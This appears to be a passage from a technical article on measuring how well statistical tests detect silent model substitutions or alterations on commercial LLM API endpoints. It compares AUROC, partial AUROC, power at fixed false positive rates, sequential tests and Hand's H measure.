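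An even less useful detector can have the same area. Suppose one unaltered case in ten scores above every altered case, perhaps because those requests reached unusual hardware, and the other nine score below every altered case. The curve then runs along the bottom edge to a false positive rate of 10 per cent before rising straight to the top. The area is again 0.90, but the detector catches no altered cases at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. With an area of 0.90, the true positive rate at a 1 per cent false positive rate can be anywhere from 0 to 91 per cent.

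Averages over TinyChange may hide something close to the all-or-nothing shape, because the benchmark mixes very strong variants with very weak ones. If the scores were normal with equal spreads, logprob tracking's overall area of 0.915 would correspond to 35 per cent detection at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but the real figure could be much higher. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues evaluated detectors by cost, area and a sensitivity based on the area, so their results don't show whether it is higher.

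### Rare changes and hourly tests

An hourly test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent raises about 88 false alarms per endpoint per year, since a year has 8,760 hours. In the logprob tracking study, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Even if all of those were real and the detector caught every one, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it always compares one altered case with one unaltered case, however rare alterations are.

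To limit false alarms to one a year, the auditor needs a false positive rate of about 0.011 per cent. At that threshold the smooth detector catches an alteration in only 3 per cent of tests. But the auditor tests every hour, so a lasting change that one test misses can be caught by a later one. If the tests are independent and always compare new outputs with outputs from before the change, the alarm comes after 33 hours on average.

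The all-or-nothing detector catches 80 per cent of alterations in the first hour, but its ROC curve doesn't show whether further tests would catch the rest. They won't if those alterations don't affect the score, as a new sampling temperature doesn't affect the logprobs. If the detector instead fails at random in a fifth of tests, whatever the alteration, the next test or two will almost certainly catch the ones it missed.

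Benchmarks are also too small to check such strict thresholds. With 1,000 scores from unaltered models, the ten highest determine the threshold for a false positive rate of 1 per cent. That is too few scores to set a threshold for a rate of one in 8,760, so the experimenter would have to collect many more or assume a shape for the upper tail of the distribution.

### Alarms on live endpoints

The rules that researchers have used on commercial endpoints differ considerably from the settings in which they measured the areas:

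| | Benchmark | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking: outputs compared | 10 against 10 | Latest 24 against previous 24, every hour |
| Logprob tracking: threshold | All possible values | At least 12 standard deviations above the running mean, and above 1.0 |
| Logprob tracking: result | Area of 0.915 | 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints |
| B3IT: outputs compared | 3 new against 50 reference outputs on each of 5 prompts | The same for almost all endpoints, once a day |
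| B3IT: threshold | All possible values | Distance below 0.5 for at least four days, then above it for as long |
| B3IT: result | Area of 0.9 | Changes on 8 of 53 endpoints |

Logprob tracking's live rule is far less sensitive than its benchmark results suggest. A statistic of 1.0 means that the tokens' average logprobs moved by 1.0 on average, a change in probability by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning at a very low learning rate is unlikely to move them that far. The statistic can separate a model altered this way from its original in the benchmark, but the change would probably not trigger the live alarm.

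The live rule is also slow because, just after a change, most of the latest 24 responses still come from the old model. The statistic reaches its full size only after 24 hours, and a day later it is back to normal because both windows contain only the new model's responses. If a change moves every token's logprob by 2.0, the statistic passes 1.0 after about 12 hours. If the provider reverses that change after six hours, the statistic reaches only about 0.5 and doesn't trigger an alarm.

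The rule's false positive rate is uncertain. If the unaltered statistics were normally distributed, a value 12 standard deviations above the mean would practically never occur. For a distribution of unknown shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 0.7 per cent of values lie that far above the mean, which would allow up to 60 false alarms a year with hourly tests. The live results give a tighter limit, because the study covered 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 tests, and even if all 37 flags were false, the rate was only about one in 10,000. Nobody can estimate the true positive rate this way, because the number of changes the rule missed is unknown.

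Chauvin and colleagues counted nine flags on Fireworks AI's endpoints in 4.1 endpoint-years and none on OpenAI's in 6.9. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 flags. Two changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid versions of the same models, so the 37 flags represent fewer than 37 separate events. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. That counts as a correct detection under their definition, but a customer who cares only about the weights would call it a false alarm.

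B3IT's live rule reduces false alarms by requiring a high distance to persist for several days. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored only the 53 endpoints on which they had found at least one border input. With five evenly split border inputs, an unaltered endpoint's distance reaches 0.5 on about one day in 1,000, so four such days in a row are extremely unlikely. But one endpoint had only one border input. If two tokens were equally likely on that input, the distance could reach 0.5 by chance on a quarter of days, and the chance of this happening on four given days in a row would be 1 in 256.

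Requiring persistence can also make the alarm miss real changes. It may never go off if a provider switches to a cheaper model for a few hours each evening, or if a lasting change moves the score only slightly past the threshold. A score that exceeds 0.5 on 80 per cent of days does so on four given days in a row only 41 per cent of the time.

Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of B3IT's eight detections. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other detections concern DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected its own endpoint for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have made a similar swap. The confirmed case is good evidence that the alarm works on gross alterations,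 but little evidence that it works on the subtle ones that make up much of TinyChange.

Eight detections in 23 days on 53 endpoints amount to 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the logprob tracking study. This doesn't show that B3IT is more sensitive, because the two studies monitored different endpoints at different times, and eight events are too few for a reliable rate.

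### Measures at a fixed false positive rate

The most direct measure for an auditor is the true positive rate at a false positive rate the auditor can accept. That false positive rate is the acceptable number of false alarms per year divided by the number of tests per year. An auditor who runs hourly tests and accepts one false alarm a month can use a rate of 12/8,760, or 0.14 per cent. At that rate, the smooth detector catches 12 per cent of alterations per test and the all-or-nothing detector catches 80 per cent.

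An experimenter who doesn't know the auditor's limit exactly can use the partial AUROC, the area under only the left part of the ROC curve. Dividing it by the width of that part gives the average true positive rate over those false positive rates:

average true positive rate = (area under the curve from 0 to f) / f

For false positive rates up to 5 per cent, this average is 0.41 for the smooth detector and 0.805 for the all-or-nothing one. A detector that scores at random gets 0.025, so the usual baseline of 0.5 doesn't apply to a partial AUROC.

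The choice of f can decide which detector has the larger partial area if the two curves cross within the range. A small f also makes the result less certain. With 1,000 unaltered scores and f set to 1 per cent, the partial area depends on how the altered scores compare with only the ten highest unaltered ones.

Statisticians usually report a test's true positive rate, or power, at a chosen significance level, which is the false positive rate the test is supposed to have. If the test's actual false positive rate matches that level, the two rates give one point on its ROC curve. Gao and colleagues report that Model Equality Testing has a median power of 77.4 per cent at a significance level of 5 per cent. They used 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages, with an average of 10 completions per prompt and up to 50 tokens per completion. The altered models were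 quantized and watermarked versions of five Mistral and Llama models. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording that lets a provider recognise its own text.

The same method's 0.670 on TinyChange is an area, so it can't be compared directly with this power of 77.4 per cent. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, that power is compatible with any area from 0.74 to 0.99, and would correspond to 0.955 if the scores were normal with equal spreads. Under the same assumption, an area of 0.670 would correspond to a power of only 15 per cent. Both experiments used about the same number of prompts, completions and tokens, so the gap probably comes mostly from the many extremely small alterations in TinyChange.

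The median also doesn't show that the test had much lower power against 16-bit copies of the 32-bit originals than against the other alterations. An average over all the alterations, like the one used for the 0.670, would have reflected this.

A significance level that suits a single audit can be useless for monitoring. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 at a significance level of 1 per cent. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. They flagged 11, when chance alone should have produced fewer than one. An hourly test at the same level would produce about 88 false alarms a year on each endpoint.

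### Tests that allow repeated looks

If an auditor repeats a test at a 5 per cent significance level on an unaltered model, the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds one half after 14 independent tests. A stricter threshold for each test solves this but still treats each result separately, so weak evidence from many tests never adds up. Sequential tests accumulate that evidence.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a sequential test that works like a series of bets against the claim that the model is unaltered. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one. A scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. If b is the original's score and b′ the current model's, the wealth changes as follows:

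new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))

The function φ is a small neural network that the auditor trains only on earlier answers. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so the wealth can't become negative. If the model is unaltered, b and b′ have the same distribution and φ(b) − φ(b′) averages 0, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the network has learned. In that case, by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who raises the alarm at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check the wealth.

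Suppose each prompt multiplies the wealth by either 1.2 or 0.8. With an unaltered model, the two factors are equally likely, so the average factor is 1. If an alteration makes the factor 1.2 on 60 per cent of prompts, the wealth grows by about 2 per cent per prompt and typically reaches 20 after about 150 prompts.

Richter and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training, saved ten copies along the way and compared the toxicity of their answers with the original's. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the copies closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time. When it compared a model with itself, it raised false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time at every number of prompts up to 4,000. They ran this check only 24 times per model, so a share below 5 per cent means at most one false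 alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21 per cent. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence about false alarms than the experiment.

The test can also ignore differences the auditor considers harmless, which is another way to decide which models count as unaltered. The auditor sets a tolerance ε, and the method divides each factor by e^ε, so the wealth grows only if the two sets of scores differ by more than the tolerance. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to the distance they had measured between one model's answers under two sampling settings.

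However, the test detects only changes that affect the chosen behaviour, so a toxicity test can miss a drop in programming skill. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, which may not show up on ordinary prompts.

The test works less well when monitoring goes on for months before anything changes. In the example with factors of 1.2 and 0.8, an unaltered model typically reduces the wealth to about a billionth after 1,000 prompts, even though the average stays at 1 because a few lucky runs balance many losing ones. A later alteration would then take about 1,160 prompts to detect instead of 150. The wealth falls less if the network learns to bet little while the models agree. The auditor can also restart the test every month, but each restart brings a new 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

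Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM control charts as a possible improvement on their own rule. A CUSUM chart adds up how far each standardised score exceeds an allowance k, and it never lets the total fall below 0:

new total = max(0, old total + score − k)

The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. The total cannot become negative, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm. For the smooth detector, with k at half the separation and a limit that gives one false alarm a year, the average delay is about five hours by a standard approximation. A separate test every hour with the same number of false alarms took 33 hours. Both figures assume that successive scores are independent, but scores from logprob tracking's live windows are not, because successive comparisons share almost all of their outputs.

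### Hand's criticism of the area

Choosing a threshold implies a view of how bad a missed alteration is compared with a false alarm. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that the AUROC weights these two errors differently for each detector, even though it covers every threshold and so seems to require no such view.

Let c be the cost of a missed alteration divided by the combined cost of one miss and one false alarm, so c is 0.5 if both cost the same. If a share π₁ of cases are altered and a share π₀ are unaltered, the average loss per case at a given threshold is proportional to:

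c × π₁ × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − c) × π₀ × false positive rate

Each c has its own best threshold. For a smooth ROC curve that never becomes steeper from left to right, this threshold is the score at which a case has probability c of being unaltered. Someone who is unsure about c can average the smallest possible losses over a range of c values, giving more plausible values more weight. Hand shows that this average equals 2π₀π₁(1 − AUROC) if each threshold's weight is proportional to how many cases have that score. But the scores differ between detectors, so the weights on c differ too. Hand likens this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

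The two detectors with an area of 0.90 show the effect. In a set of 100 cases, half of them altered, the all-or-nothing detector gives 40 altered cases higher scores than any unaltered case, so 40 per cent of the weight falls on c = 0, where a miss is harmless. Of the other 60 cases, 50 are unaltered, so the remaining weight falls on c = 50/60, where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The smooth detector's weights cover the whole range from 0 to 1, with about 60 per cent between 0.1 and 0.9. A person's view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm would not change in this way with the choice of detector.

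Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector. By default, the weights are highest at c = 0.5 and fall to 0 at both extremes. H is 0 if the two groups have identical scores and 1 if the detector separates them perfectly. When half of the cases are altered, H is 0.52 for the smooth detector and 0.70 for the all-or-nothing one. When only one case in 10,000 is altered, H is almost 0 for the smooth detector and about 0.80 for the all-or-nothing one. This is because only the all-or-nothing detector can catch alterations without raising many false alarms.

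Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, because a threshold that is best on one data set may not be best on the next. Suppose instead that the user takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold and that all values of c are equally likely. The expected loss, on a scale where a miss and a false alarm together cost 2, is then:

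2π₀π₁(1 − AUROC) + (π₀² + π₁²)/2

The weights on c no longer depend on the detector, so for a given mix of cases, a higher area always means a lower expected loss. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered cases, the loss is 0.25 for a perfect detector and 0.30 for both detectors with an area of 0.90.

Flach and colleagues also show that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve. This curve plots the smallest possible loss against the costs and the mix of cases. They find Hand's default weights no less arbitrary than equal weights. They add that the AUROC's meaning as a probability of correct ranking doesn't depend on costs, so Hand's criticism doesn't affect that meaning.

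The reply shows that the AUROC can be a consistent measure of expected loss, but it describes a user who sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, which an auditor monitoring an endpoint would not do. When alterations are rare, that case is almost always unaltered, and on average about half of all unaltered cases score above it. With hourly tests, that means about 4,380 false alarms a year. Hand assumes that the user chooses the threshold deliberately, which is closer to what an auditor does, and his criticism is a good reason not to choose an alarm by its AUROC alone.

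H is hard to use for this purpose, though, because it requires the share of altered cases, which nobody outside the providers knows. A limit on false alarms is easier to set. An auditor with time to investigate one false alarm a month can apply that limit to every detector and compare how many changes each catches and how quickly.
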